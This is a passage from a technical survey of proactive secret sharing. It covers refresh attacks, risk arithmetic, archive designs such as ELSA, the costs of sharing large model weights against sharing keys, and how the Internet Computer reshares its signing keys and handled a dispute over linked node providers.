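*On Proactive Secret Sharing Schemes* (Nikov and Nikova, 2005) shows that the 1995 scheme fails under a more lenient rule that counts such a custodian in only one period. In the small example, an attacker copies custodian 1's old share, 10, before the defenders restart that machine. The attacker then takes over custodian 2 just as the refresh begins and sees that its three refresh values add up to 10. Those values come from lines through zero, so their sum also lies on a line through zero. That line has a height of 10 at *x* = 2, so its slope is 5. The attacker adds 5 to the stolen share and gets 15, which leaves a remainder of 4, custodian 1's new share.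 Combining this with custodian 2's new share, 1, gives the secret, 7.

The attacker controlled only one machine at a time. But under the 1995 rule, custodian 2 also counts as corrupt in the old period, making two corruptions when 2-of-3 sharing can withstand only one. Herzberg and colleagues therefore did not claim to prevent this attack. In a 2007 follow-up, *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes*, Nikov, Nikova and Preneel acknowledged the problem with the lenient rule, which is that custodians have both their old and new shares during the refresh. In the example, the attacker doesn't need to work out the slope, because the old shares of custodians 1 and 2 are enough to recover the secret.

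The criticism still shows that the original limit is stricter than it looks. If an attacker corrupts *t* − 1 custodians during a refresh, the proof holds only if they corrupt no others in the period before or after it. Nikov and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, the attacker may corrupt at most *t* − 1 custodians over two consecutive periods. An organisation that refreshes its shares weekly should therefore ask how many custodians an attacker could take over in two weeks.

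Nikov and colleagues also found that several later schemes can be attacked even under the 1995 rule. Those schemes were meant to withstand attackers with unlimited computing power, but their custodians broadcast information to prove that they were really sharing zero, and an attacker could use that information to update the useful part of a stolen share. They say cryptographers had commonly expected refresh to be easy to add to existing schemes.

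### How much refresh could reduce the risk

Suppose five custodians share a secret under a 3-of-5 scheme, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being compromised by an attacker in any given week. This rate is illustrative.

Without refresh, the attacker can collect shares all year. Each custodian has a chance *p* = 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41 percent, of falling at least once. The chance that at least three of the five fall is

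10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵,

which is about 33 percent. If the custodians refresh their shares every week and the defenders evict every intruder before the next refresh, the attacker has to take three custodians in the same week. Putting *p* = 0.01 into the formula gives a chance of about one in 100,000 per week, or about 0.05 percent over the year.

| Refresh and eviction | Chance of losing the secret within a year |
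|---|---|
| Never | 33% |
| Every 13 weeks | 5.9% |
| Every 4 weeks | 0.75% |
| Every week | 0.05% |

When the risk is small, halving the period cuts it to roughly a quarter, because there are twice as many periods but three break-ins within any given one are about eight times less likely.

Refresh and eviction only work together. If the shares change weekly but intruders stay in place, the intruders receive the new shares, and the risk goes back up to 33 percent. The risk is just as high if the defenders evict every intruder but keep the old shares. If each intruder stays through one refresh before eviction, the compromised custodian counts as corrupt in two periods, and the yearly risk rises from 0.05 percent to about a third of one percent.

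The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Obelheiro, Bessani and colleagues (2006) call it a strong assumption that researchers have repeatedly questioned. They discuss using different components in each system so that one flaw does not affect them all. If the example also included a 0.1 percent chance per year that a single flaw compromises three custodians at once, that risk alone would be twice the risk that remains with weekly refresh, and refreshing more often would not reduce it. In the Ronin bridge theft, attackers obtained five of nine keys.

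### Clocks and delays

The 1995 scheme depends on messages arriving on time. A custodian who sends nothing during a refresh counts as misbehaving, and an accused custodian has to respond before the others decide who cheated. Schultz points out that on a network with unpredictable delays, honest custodians can miss these deadlines and look guilty.

Some researchers therefore designed refresh protocols for asynchronous systems, in which messages and computers may be arbitrarily slow. Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse describe one such protocol in *APSS* and prove it correct. They argue that, unlike protocols that rely on timing, it withstands some attacks that slow machines or delay messages.

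But without deadlines, the refresh may not finish in time. *Proactive Resilience through Architectural Hybridization* (Sousa, Neves and Veríssimo, 2006) explains that nobody can guarantee an asynchronous system will finish its work, including the refresh, before attackers corrupt more machines than it can tolerate. Defenders may assume that attackers need a month to compromise enough custodians, but a refresh with no time limit could take longer.

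*Proactive Resilience* (Sousa, 2007) illustrates this with CODEX, a service for storing secrets that uses the protocol by Zhou and colleagues to refresh its key shares. Its designers said it could refresh them every few minutes. In Sousa's scenario, one attacker slows the clocks on some of the servers and holds back the messages that would start a refresh, giving a second attacker plenty of time to collect shares from those servers one by one. CODEX's stated assumptions allow this because they put no limit on how slowly a clock may run. Sousa confirmed from the CODEX code what starts a refresh, and argued the rest from the published design.

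Starting each recovery on time would not be enough. Sousa examined another system in which a hardware timer does this, but the recovery then runs as an ordinary task that an attacker can delay. Its designers suggested alerting an administrator when recovery takes too long. Sousa replied that an attacker who controls the clock can also hide the delay.

The 1995 scheme avoids this contradiction because Herzberg and colleagues explicitly assume a common clock and prompt message delivery. To make these assumptions hold under attack, Sousa proposes running the refresh in its own small, protected subsystem with dependable timing, while the rest of the system runs without deadlines. A secret-sharing prototype could withstand any number of intrusions over its lifetime, as long as there was no more than one per second. This holds only if attackers cannot enter or slow the protected subsystem.

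Schultz's more practical answer is to allow extra time. An operator might choose a group in which more than three failures within 24 hours are acceptably unlikely, then start a refresh every 12 hours so that each has time to finish. Schultz argues that widespread network outages are usually short. This is a good argument for accidental outages, but a weaker one for an attacker who causes delays on purpose.

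Schultz also found that an attacker could exploit a single delayed custodian. Suppose the attacker cuts off an honest custodian, so that it misses a refresh and keeps its old share while the others erase theirs. If the attacker later takes over enough of the others, it could use their signing keys to trick the isolated custodian into believing that the old refresh is still under way and revealing its share. Schultz prevents this with forward-secure signatures, in which custodians update their signing keys so that the new keys cannot sign messages for earlier periods.

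Frequent restarts can make the secret unavailable, because a machine cannot take part while it is restarting. In 3-of-5 sharing, if two custodians are corrupt and a third is restarting, the remaining two cannot rebuild the secret. Waiting for a scheduled restart also gives a detected intruder more time. *Resilient Intrusion Tolerance through Proactive and Reactive Recovery*, by Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, therefore combines scheduled restarts with a service that lets healthy machines restart others that appear compromised.

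### Old shares that survive

Like Ostrovsky and Yung's method, the 1995 scheme fails if old shares survive. In the 2-of-3 example, suppose a thief has custodian 1's original share, 10. If the thief finds a backup of custodian 2's original share, 2, years later, they can still recover the secret, 7.

The custodians must also erase the refresh values they exchanged. Custodian 1's refresh values added up to 5, which turned its old share of 10 into its new share of 4. A thief with the old share and a log of those values can work out the new share without breaking into the machine again. For this reason, Nikov and Nikova describe erasure by honest custodians as essential.

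Schultz assumes that an attacker can record all network traffic, then break into a custodian and use the keys found there to read earlier messages. Schultz's protocol therefore also uses forward-secure encryption, which prevents a custodian's current key from opening messages from past periods, but the custodian must still destroy its old keys.

No study appears to have measured how often custodians fail to erase old shares in practice. During a refresh, custodians can check that another custodian's new share is correct, but not that the machine holding it has deleted the old one.

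### Changing the custodians

The scheme of Herzberg and colleagues keeps the same custodians for as long as the secret lasts. Over many years, though, people leave, machines break, and managers may prefer to replace a compromised machine rather than trust a repaired one. They may also want to raise the threshold when new software flaws make break-ins easier.

Handing shares to new custodians during a normal refresh is unsafe because an old custodian would calculate a new share and pass it to its successor, leaving both with a copy. In a 2-of-3 scheme, an attacker who controls one old custodian and one new one could then have two different new shares and rebuild the secret.

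Schultz's solution combines refresh with the method for restoring lost shares. Each old custodian adds a zero-sharing to its share, along with a mask that equals zero only at the new custodian's number. The new custodian can use the results to calculate its own share and nothing else, and the old custodians never see that share. No old custodian can have the same number as a new one, because it could then work out the new custodian's share.

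Doing this without a common clock requires a larger group. Schultz's scheme needs seven custodians to tolerate two corrupt ones, while the 1995 scheme needs five. The amount of data it exchanges grows with the fourth power of the number of custodians, which is still an improvement on the protocol by Zhou and colleagues. Schultz reports that an implementation of the Zhou protocol exchanged 47 kilobytes per refresh to tolerate one corrupt server, 3.4 megabytes for two and 220 megabytes for three. These figures are for refreshing a key, not a file the size of a model. CHURP, a protocol from 2019, addresses the same problem for blockchain networks, where custodians come and go.

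Adding random polynomials with a constant term of zero, as in the 1995 scheme, is still a standard way to refresh shares of a key. *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) uses this method in a service where several servers jointly apply a secret key to a client's data without seeing the data or assembling the key. The service relies on mathematics intended to resist quantum computers. The servers must erase their old shares, and the service ties each request to a single period so that they cannot accidentally mix old and new ones. The servers can also pass the key to a new group with a different threshold.

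*FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (Kao, 2026) includes a share refresh protocol in a scheme that lets custodians jointly produce signatures under ML-DSA, a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. In one version, three of five custodians can produce a signature in 5.8 milliseconds with the help of a coordinator in protected hardware. Signing keys matter for weight security because the machines that hold the weights may run any software that carries a valid signature. Kao's scheme begins with a trusted dealer who has the whole key, whereas Sharma and Srivastava's servers generate their key jointly, so the whole key never exists in one place.

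## ELSA: proactive secret sharing for large archives

Refreshing the shares of a 32-byte key takes almost no storage or network traffic. A two-terabyte model is about 62 billion times larger, so a developer who splits the weights instead of a key needs a lot of both. Cryptographers who design long-term archives already face this problem, because they want to keep whole files, such as medical records, secret for decades without relying on encryption.

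*ELSA* (Geihs and Buchmann, 2018) describes an archive of this kind. Geihs and Buchmann point out that an owner can renew the proof that nobody has altered a file, but cannot renew the file's secrecy. A thief who copies an encrypted file can store it until somebody breaks the encryption ("harvest now, decrypt later"). Waiting doesn't help a thief who holds too few Shamir shares to reconstruct the file.

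### How ELSA stores and checks files

The owner uses Shamir's method to split each file among several custodians, cutting large files into chunks and sharing each chunk separately. Two other services help prove that the files are unaltered.

The owner signs each file and makes a commitment to it, which is a short value that fixes the file's contents without revealing them. The owner then builds a tree from the commitments using a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. The function combines the commitments in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single value covers all the files. A timestamp service signs this value with the date, and an evidence service stores it. The custodians keep the information needed to show that each file matches its commitment. To check one file out of 12,000, a reader needs only 14 fingerprints from its branch of the tree.

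Signature schemes weaken as computers improve. Before the old signatures can be forged, the evidence service obtains a new timestamp, made with a stronger signature, that covers the old one. Someone who later learns to forge the old signatures gains nothing, because the new timestamp proves which ones existed while forgery was still infeasible. The evidence service can do this without seeing the files. But commitments also weaken over time, and to renew them the owner has to retrieve every file. In an extended version of ELSA, Muth, Geihs and colleagues (2020) divided this job among several users. They left open whether the commitments could be renewed without the data's owner.

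In ELSA, either the custodians refresh the shares by exchanging messages, as in the 1995 scheme, or the owner retrieves the files and splits them again. Geihs and Buchmann used the second method in their tests. Smith (2024), in *Long-Term Secure Archival Using Proactively Secret-Shared Datastores*, knew of no secure archive whose custodians refreshed shares among themselves. When the owner does the refresh, an attacker on the owner's computer at the time can take everything without corrupting any custodian.

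*PROPYLA* (Geihs, Karvelas and colleagues, 2018), an earlier design from the same group, also hides which files the owner reads. The paper's example is genome data, where the places someone looks up can reveal which condition they are investigating. At every access, the owner's computer moves blocks of data to new positions and makes new shares of them, so that the custodians cannot follow the blocks. Hiding access patterns would add little for model weights, because a machine normally loads the whole model.

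### What the tests measured

Geihs and Buchmann simulated a doctor's office that adds ten 10-kilobyte files every month for 100 years. Four custodians held the shares, and any three could rebuild a file. The owner refreshed the shares every five years. Timestamps lasted two years, and commitments lasted ten. They compared ELSA with LINCOS, a 2017 system that timestamps each file separately.

| | LINCOS | ELSA |
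|---|---|---|
| Running the whole simulation | 6.81 hours | 24 minutes |
| Renewing the timestamps near the end | 21.89 minutes | 0.34 seconds |
| Final storage at the evidence service | 1.75 GB | 17.27 MB |
| Final storage at each custodian | 559 MB | 748 MB |

PROPYLA also handles each file separately. Geihs and colleagues estimated that after 100 years, renewing the protection would take about one minute for 256 files of 100 kilobytes and 256 minutes for 65,536 files. They calculated these times by counting operations and ignored network delays. They suggested hash trees as an improvement, and ELSA uses them.

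These results apply only partly to model weights. The 12,000 files total 120 megabytes, and a two-terabyte model is nearly 17,000 times larger. Most of what each ELSA custodian stores is integrity data, which grows with the number of files, not their size. A model kept in a few large files would need very little integrity data, but it would also gain little from ELSA's main improvement over LINCOS. The test ran on a single computer, so it did not measure the time and bandwidth needed to send shares between sites, which matter most for a large model.

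The test settings would also give a patient thief plenty of time. If each custodian had a 1 percent chance of being compromised each week, the illustrative rate used for the 1995 scheme, an attacker would have about a 97 percent chance of compromising three of the four within five years. With only four custodians, an attacker could also destroy the data by destroying two shares.

### Refreshing a two-terabyte model

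Many long-term storage systems set the threshold just above half the number of custodians, according to *Evaluating DV/CV-QKD Architectures for SAFE Long-Term Secure Storage* (2026). With five custodians, that means 3-of-5 sharing. In a refresh, each custodian sends a share-sized message to each of the other four, for a total of 20 messages.

| | Two-terabyte model | 32-byte key |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for all five shares | 10 TB | 160 bytes |
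| Traffic for one refresh | 40 TB | 640 bytes |
| Traffic for a year of weekly refreshes | 2,080 TB | about 33 KB |

The traffic grows roughly with the square of the number of custodians. Nine custodians would store 18 terabytes and exchange 144 terabytes per refresh.

A company that runs large data centres could handle this traffic. In the five-custodian case, each custodian sends eight terabytes, which takes a little under two hours at 10 gigabits per second. Checking the messages is harder. If custodians applied Feldman's method separately to every 32-byte piece of the model, each would compute and publish 125 billion disguised numbers per refresh. Even at 32 bytes each, sending these numbers to the other custodians would add 80 terabytes of traffic across all five.

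In *SAFE*, Buchmann, Dessouky and colleagues (2020) called long-term storage of this kind "prohibitively costly and impractical". They objected that the commitments take too much computing for large files and that every two custodians need a perfectly secure channel between them. Their alternative makes and renews the shares inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. They report that this is efficient even for large files. Refreshing the shares centrally also moves less data, because collecting three shares and sending out five new ones takes 16 terabytes instead of 40. But anyone who defeats the protected hardware can get the whole secret from one place.

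A thief could record the shares in transit, so Geihs and Buchmann recommend sending them over channels that stay secure against unlimited computing power, or using very strong encryption such as AES-256 where such channels are unavailable. With AES-256, a thief who recorded the first distribution of shares could rebuild the file if anyone ever broke the cipher. *MULTISS* (2025), a design for long-term storage, is based on the principle that lasting secrecy requires perfect security at every step.

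LINCOS achieves this with quantum key distribution, which uses quantum states to give two sites a shared random key that an eavesdropper cannot learn. The sites use up one byte of key for every byte they send. Smith reports that the network behind LINCOS produced only 40 kilobytes of key per second. At that rate, sending one two-terabyte share would take about 19 months.

Refresh traffic also conflicts with limits on outgoing data. RAND's suggested SL4 limit would let about 100 gigabytes a year leave a protected setup that holds a two-terabyte model. If the same limit applied to each custodian, a single refresh would use 80 years of its allowance. A monitor could not easily exempt refresh messages, because they look like random numbers, as does encrypted stolen data. The draft SL5 standard forbids direct network links between weight enclaves. If custodians had to follow that rule, they would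 need to carry 40 terabytes on physical media for every refresh.

### Cheaper ways to share a large file

Packed secret sharing puts several pieces of the secret into one polynomial, giving up some of the randomness in Shamir's method to make room for them. *Centralized Repair of Multiple Node Failures* (2016) includes the formula for the best possible trade:

*K* = *N* − *r* − *z*,

where *K* is the size of the secret measured in shares, *N* is the number of custodians, *r* is the number of shares they can afford to lose, and *z* is the number of custodians who can pool their shares and still learn nothing. Shamir's 3-of-5 sharing has *r* = 2 and *z* = 2, so *K* = 1 and each share is as large as the secret. Reducing either *r* or *z* to 1 gives *K* = 2, which halves the shares.

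Relying on encryption can also save a lot of storage. *Secure Archival is Hard... Really Hard* (Smith, Tabassum and colleagues, 2024) describes AONT-RS, which encrypts the data with a random key and combines that key with a fingerprint of the encrypted data. It then spreads the encrypted data and the combined key across the custodians, with enough redundancy to survive some losses. *Physalia* (2026), a design for decentralised storage, uses this type of sharing because each share is only about 1/*t* of the data's size. A commercial storage system that IBM later acquired used AONT-RS. But if someone breaks the encryption or the fingerprint function, even a single share can reveal data.

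| Method, with five custodians | Storage for two terabytes | Traffic for one refresh | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir, any three rebuild | 10 TB | 40 TB | Nothing |
| Packed, *r* = 1 and *z* = 2 | 5 TB | 20 TB | Losing two shares destroys the model |
| Packed, *r* = 2 and *z* = 1 | 5 TB | 20 TB | Two custodians together can learn something about the weights |
| AONT-RS, any three rebuild | About 3.3 TB | Someone must encode the whole model again | Secrecy depends on encryption |
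| Encrypted weights, with a 3-of-5 shared key | 2 TB per copy, plus 160 bytes | 640 bytes | Secrecy depends on encryption, and refresh leaves the key unchanged |

*Communication Efficient Secret Sharing* (2015) shows how a reader can reduce the total download without weakening security, by contacting more custodians than the minimum and downloading less from each. In the 3-of-5 case, reading from all five would cut the download from six terabytes to about 3.3. The saving applies only when someone rebuilds the model, and each custodian still stores a full-sized share.

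### Splitting the weights or the key

If the weights are encrypted and only the key is split, refreshing the shares takes almost no work, so custodians could do it every hour. Smith thinks a secret-shared archive could manage keys very securely, since keys take up negligible space compared with the data they protect.

Small shares are also easier to steal. An intruder can copy a 32-byte share instantly, and no limit on outgoing data could realistically stop it. Shares of the weights are two terabytes each, so a thief must get far more data past the defences. Refresh also makes partial theft much harder, because a thief who leaks a few gigabytes of one custodian's share each week cannot combine them with pieces of another custodian's share from a different week.

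Smith adds that some versions of Shamir's method are vulnerable to attackers who learn only a little about each share, for example from a machine's electrical or timing behaviour. In the worst case, one bit from every share is enough to recover the secret. A key is easier to steal this way than a large file because it is a single chunk, while a thief would need this kind of leak for every chunk of the file.

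The more serious difference is that a leaked key decrypts every copy encrypted with it, including copies stolen years earlier, because refresh leaves the key unchanged. Splitting the weights themselves avoids this weakness while they are in storage.

### Changing the key

To replace a key, the developer decrypts the weights, encrypts them under a new key and splits the new key among the custodians. The developer must also delete the old copies, including backups, and the custodians must destroy all their shares of the old key. How much this helps depends on what a thief already has.

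| What the thief has | Effect of changing the key |
|---|---|
| The encrypted weights but not the key | The copy stays unreadable, unless enough old key shares survive or the encryption fails |
| The key but not the encrypted weights | The key becomes useless |
| The encrypted weights and the key | None, because the thief can already read the weights |
| The encrypted weights, and later a way to break the encryption | None, because the stolen copy still uses the old encryption |

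A developer who doesn't know about a theft cannot tell which row applies. Changing the key on a schedule helps here, because a thief who copies the encrypted weights has to obtain the key before the custodians destroy it and can't wait several years for someone to make a mistake.

Re-encrypting a large archive is slow. Smith and colleagues calculate that reading all 37.9 petabytes of a European weather archive once, at 120 terabytes a day, would take more than ten months. Reading a two-terabyte model at the same speed would take 24 minutes. The greater concern for a developer is that the machine re-encrypting the weights has both the old and new keys and can read the weights, so every key change creates another opportunity to steal them.

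### How long weights need to stay secret

Shamir's method is the safer choice for data that must stay secret longer than encryption can be trusted. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) uses Mosca's inequality to identify such data. Suppose data must stay secret for *x* years, an attack that can break its encryption is *z* years away, and the owner needs *y* years to move to something stronger. The data is at risk if *x* is greater than *z* − *y*. If the attack is 20 years away and the move takes five, a medical record that must stay secret for 80 years is at risk, but model weights that must stay secret for three years are not.

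The cost of storing stolen data would not deter a weight thief. The same study estimates that storing 1 percent of the traffic it considers would cost around a billion dollars a year, but an encrypted two-terabyte model fits on a single drive.

No study appears to have measured how quickly weights lose their value. A model's commercial value probably falls within a few years, as developers release better ones. A model that can help someone build a weapon could remain dangerous for longer, though stealing it would add little danger once equally capable models were freely available.

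The strength of encryption is also uncertain. Smith wrote in 2024 that more than twenty years of research had produced no practical attack on the full version of AES, the usual cipher for stored files. This is good evidence that AES is secure, but nobody has proved it. A general proof would have to settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

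AES is a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt a file. Public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secrets without sharing a key first, depends on different mathematical problems. A large quantum computer could break RSA, a widely used public-key system, and several of its intended replacements depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An attack on RSA or on lattices would not by itself open a file encrypted with AES. But if the developer had sent the AES key under the broken system, a thief who recorded the exchange could recover the key and open the file. A thief could also recover shares of the weights that custodians sent this way, so splitting the weights removes the dependence on unproven mathematics only if the channels are as secure as the splitting itself.

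For most models, then, full-size shares seem a poor use of money compared with strong encryption and a key split into shares. They make more sense if a model must stay secret for decades. Even then, a developer could first try encrypting the weights several times with different ciphers, as an archive called ArchiveSafeLT does. Smith and colleagues explain that a properly designed combination is at least as secure as its strongest cipher. It still depends on unproven mathematics, but a thief would have to break every layer, and the encrypted weights would take up about two terabytes instead of the ten needed for full-size shares.

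## The Internet Computer: a network that refreshes its key shares on a schedule

Key shares are small enough for custodians to refresh constantly. The Internet Computer, a public network, already refreshes the shares of its signing keys. It is a blockchain, a single agreed record kept by many machines with different owners, and it also runs programs called canisters. DFINITY, a Swiss foundation, created the network and develops much of its software.

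The Internet Computer's machines work in groups called subnets. According to *Enabling Bitcoin Smart Contracts on the Internet Computer* (2025), each subnet has 13 to 40 machines across the Americas, Europe and Asia. The machines hold shares of a key that signs the subnet's answers to users and its messages to other subnets. They re-share this key on a schedule, but the public key for checking its signatures stays the same.

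### Group sizes, intervals and new members

A subnet of 3*f* + 1 machines can withstand up to *f* faulty ones, such as four out of 13 or 13 out of 40, whether they have crashed or an attacker controls them. The 1995 scheme can withstand two out of five, but it needs a common clock and messages to arrive promptly. According to the Internet Computer's *Subnet Keys and Subnet Signatures*, the network's protocol works even if messages arrive late and up to a third of the machines fail.

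The network schedules refreshes by counting rounds, and in each round a subnet agrees on a new block of messages. Subnets have usually refreshed their shares every 500 rounds, though the subnet that handles the network's governance has used 200. At one round a second, 500 rounds take a little over eight minutes and 200 take a little over three. An attacker who can slow a subnet's rounds delays the next refresh and gains time to collect shares, which is the problem Sousa found in systems without deadlines.

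The network refreshes its key shares every few minutes, but an intruder who stays on a machine receives each new share. An upgrade can remove the intruder because it replaces the software that holds the shares. *Upcoming Proposal*, a forum thread about a test subnet, reports two upgrades there in nearly two weeks. If that pace is typical, an intruder could stay for days, and the time available to collect shares depends far more on upgrades than on refreshes. A dishonest operator, however, still controls the machine after an upgrade.

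The network's token holders vote on which machines belong to each subnet. Most weeks they consider proposals to replace machines that have failed or become unreliable. Operators can also swap one of their own machines for another in the same data centre. The Internet Computer Wiki's *Node Provider Node Swapping Guide* limits these swaps to one per subnet every four hours, because too many at once could make the subnet lose its data.

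*Chainlink DKG* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar protocol, which can re-share a key from one period to the next and pass it from one group to another.

### How the machines pass on a key

The 1995 scheme keeps the same custodians and adds shares of zero to their existing shares. The Internet Computer uses a method from Jens Groth's 2021 paper *Non-interactive distributed key generation and key resharing*. Each old custodian splits its share among the members of the new group, who combine the pieces into new shares.

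The earlier 2-of-3 example ended with custodians 1 and 2 holding shares of 4 and 1. They can recover the secret, 7, by doubling the first share and subtracting the second. To pass the secret to a group of four, each splits its own share using a line with a random slope, say 3 for custodian 1 and 1 for custodian 2. Each new custodian then doubles the piece from custodian 1 and subtracts the piece from custodian 2, again keeping the remainder after division by 11.

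| New custodian | Piece of the old share 4 | Piece of the old share 1 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 5*x*, so any two of the four new custodians can recover the secret. Nobody had to assemble the secret during the handover.

In Groth's protocol, each old custodian publishes a single message, called a dealing. It contains the encrypted pieces, disguised coefficients like those in Feldman's method, and a proof that the pieces match the coefficients. Anyone can check the proof, so the custodians can discard a bad dealing without the accusations and replies of the 1995 scheme.

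The encryption works only for small numbers, because the recipient has to find each number by searching. DFINITY's version therefore cuts each 256-bit piece into 16 chunks of 16 bits. *Groth21 PVSS*, a cryptographer's notes on the protocol, points out that the proof limits chunk size only approximately. A dishonest custodian could exploit this to make recipients search for much longer.

Since anyone can record the public dealings, Groth's full protocol uses forward-secure encryption, as Schultz's does.

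### What a refresh costs

DFINITY describes the protocol as one of the network's more compute-intensive calculations. A DFINITY engineer reports in *Update On Recent Improvements to NIDKG Performance and Security* that new code cut the computation needed for the protocol's main steps to between 22 and 42 percent of its previous level.

*Groth21 PVSS* includes timings from another implementation with DFINITY's settings. With 1,024 recipients, creating a dealing took about 3.7 seconds and checking it took 2.2 seconds. If these times are proportional to group size, a machine in a 40-member subnet would need about 0.14 seconds to create a dealing and under four seconds to check 40 of them, which is fast enough to repeat every few minutes.

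The same method would be impractical for weights. By the formula in *Groth21 PVSS*, a dealing that passes on a 32-byte share to 40 machines takes up about 40 kilobytes, even without forward-secure encryption. If a custodian made a separate dealing for each 32-byte piece of a two-terabyte share, the dealings would take up about 2,500 terabytes.

### Signing without assembling the key

The Internet Computer's *Chain-key cryptography* says that the private key is "never reconstructed in one place". This removes the weakness in Shamir's cheque-signing machine, which held the whole key while it signed. Each machine uses its share to make a partial signature, and anyone can combine enough partial signatures into a full signature. The machines don't need to exchange any other messages.

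In the small example, a signer turns the message into a number, say 3, and raises it to the power of the secret key. With a key of 7, this gives 3⁷, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 23. The first two new custodians have shares of 1 and 6, so their partial signatures are 3¹ = 3 and 3⁶, which leaves remainder 16. Doubling the first share and subtracting the second would give the key. Because the shares are used as exponents, the matching step for the partial signatures is to square the first and divide by the second. This gives 9 ÷ 16, which in this arithmetic is also 2, so the custodians have produced the correct signature without anyone calculating the key.

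The network actually uses BLS signatures, which follow the same pattern but use a different kind of arithmetic that also lets anyone check the result. According to Internet Computer documentation, DFINITY chose BLS partly because no other scheme makes threshold signing so simple. Bitcoin transactions need another type of signature, ECDSA, for which the network uses a more complicated protocol. So even among signatures, some calculations are much easier to do with shares than others.

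### Keeping the custodians independent

Threshold custody protects a key only if the custodians are hard to corrupt together. The target for several of the network's 34-machine subnets is at most one machine per provider (the person or company responsible for the machine), per data centre and per data-centre company, and at most three per country. A subnet of that size can withstand 11 faulty machines, so under this target governments would have to seize machines in at least four countries to exceed the limit.

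The target for the governance subnet makes an exception allowing DFINITY to run several machines there. A review of one proposed change in *Subnet Management*, a forum thread about that subnet, counted 37 providers, 39 data centres and 28 countries.

Voters can replace machines when a subnet misses its targets. In a separate *Subnet Management* thread, a reviewer supported replacing machines in Belgium and the United States with ones in Canada and Georgia. The subnet's 13 machines were in data centres with only 11 owners, and the change would raise the number of owners to 13.

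These rules don't protect against a flaw that all the machines share. According to *Node infrastructure*, they all run the same operating system. The re-sharing code had such a flaw until DFINITY fixed it. DFINITY found that the code's timing and use of the processor's cache could reveal secrets to another program on the same chip, and that a malicious canister might have been able to recover a machine's keys. Every machine in a subnet runs all of that subnet's canisters, so an attacker's canister would have reached every custodian without breaking in.

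### The dispute over linked providers

Voters admit each new provider, according to the Internet Computer Wiki's *Node Provider Documentation*, but they cannot be sure that two providers are independent. This became a public dispute in 2025, when a participant in the forum thread *SYBILing nodes! 😱 Exploiting IC Network... Community Attention Required!* suspected that several providers were connected. The participant argued that a mistake can reveal a connection between providers, but nobody can prove that providers are independent.

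A DFINITY employee tested whether some of the machines were where their providers claimed by measuring how long they took to reply to devices at known locations. A signal in optical fibre can travel about 100 kilometres and back in a millisecond, so a reply within 0.851 milliseconds placed one machine within about 85 kilometres of a device in San José, Costa Rica. The fastest replies from machines said to be in Colombia took about ten milliseconds, so those machines could have been 1,000 kilometres away from the devices. The employee compared these times with those for connections from Colombia to neighbouring countries and concluded that the machines were in Colombia.

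This was good evidence of where the machines were, but not of who controlled them. One provider said that an acquaintance had joined the network as an individual, that the two had then set up a jointly owned company, and that the provider had later added four machines personally. The provider said they had declared all of this. The participant also asked how two other accounts were related to them, and was still asking two weeks later.

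DFINITY said there was no substantial evidence to justify removing any provider. It considered temporarily reducing the number of disputed machines in critical subnets and supported discussing audits. Another participant in the thread suggested recording suspected links and taking them into account when assigning machines to subnets.

The dispute shows how uncertain the number of independent custodians can be, although it did not establish that anyone had colluded or misused key shares. In a 13-machine subnet, an attacker needs five machines to exceed the limit. If one person secretly controls three of the 13, the attacker needs to corrupt only that person and two others.

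Stricter rules were slow to arrive. DFINITY's *Transparent Node Providers*, a forum post from mid-2025, acknowledged that two companies' arrangements would break a planned policy on independence. DFINITY thought full enforcement would be unfair because the network had not yet adopted the policy and the companies had bought their machines from DFINITY before they knew about it. One suggestion in *Enhancing Network Decentralization*, a discussion of new standards, was to limit each cluster of linked providers to ten machines.

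### Each machine holds all the working data

The network splits its signing keys across machines, but every machine in a subnet runs all of that subnet's programs, called canisters, and holds a copy of their data. The programs are replicated so that the machines can compare results and outvote a faulty one. This protects the results from tampering, but it also gives an attacker more machines from which to read the data. In a 13-machine subnet, an attacker may need five machines to threaten the key and only one to read the data.

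A model's weights would be working data of this kind. If a subnet could run a two-terabyte model in the ordinary way, its 13 machines would hold 13 complete copies. Refreshing the key shares would not protect those copies, and each added machine would hold another copy that could be stolen.

The machines cannot run a model the way they sign a message. Signing uses a 32-byte secret in a short calculation. A conventional model with a trillion weights uses nearly all of them to generate each token, which takes about two trillion multiplications and additions. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, but which ones they use varies, so all of them must be available.

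Besides size, another obstacle is that a model's intermediate results can reveal its weights. Much of a model's work is multiplying its weights by numbers that represent the text and adding up the results. Custodians could do a single step of this kind on shares and combine the results, much as they combine partial signatures. But while nobody knows a practical way to work out a key from its signatures, ordinary multiplication is easy to reverse. In a layer that takes 10,000 numbers as input, someone who sees the exact inputs and outputs for about 10,000 tokens can generally solve for all the layer's weights. At 100 tokens a second, collecting that many takes less than two minutes. The custodians would therefore have to keep the intermediate results hidden too, and do the steps between layers on shares, which requires secure multiparty computation.

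### Confidential hardware on the network

The Internet Computer is moving towards confidential hardware, which hides a program's memory from the machine's operator. The Internet Computer's document *Trusted Execution Environments* acknowledges that a highly skilled attacker with physical access could previously read or alter the data on a machine. The new machines use AMD processors that encrypt the memory, including the key shares. The machines also encrypt stored data with a key that depends on the individual chip and the software it is running, so another machine cannot read a copied disk.

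The rollout is still partial. A report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, describes the network's first confidential subnet, where even the machines running a program should be unable to read its data. Early tests ran without any workload, and DFINITY's engineers expected to charge more for confidential subnets because encryption adds overhead. When a developer asked in *SEV-SNP on ICP* whether operators could still read a program's data, the answer was that the confidential subnets should be secure from inspection, "but others are not".

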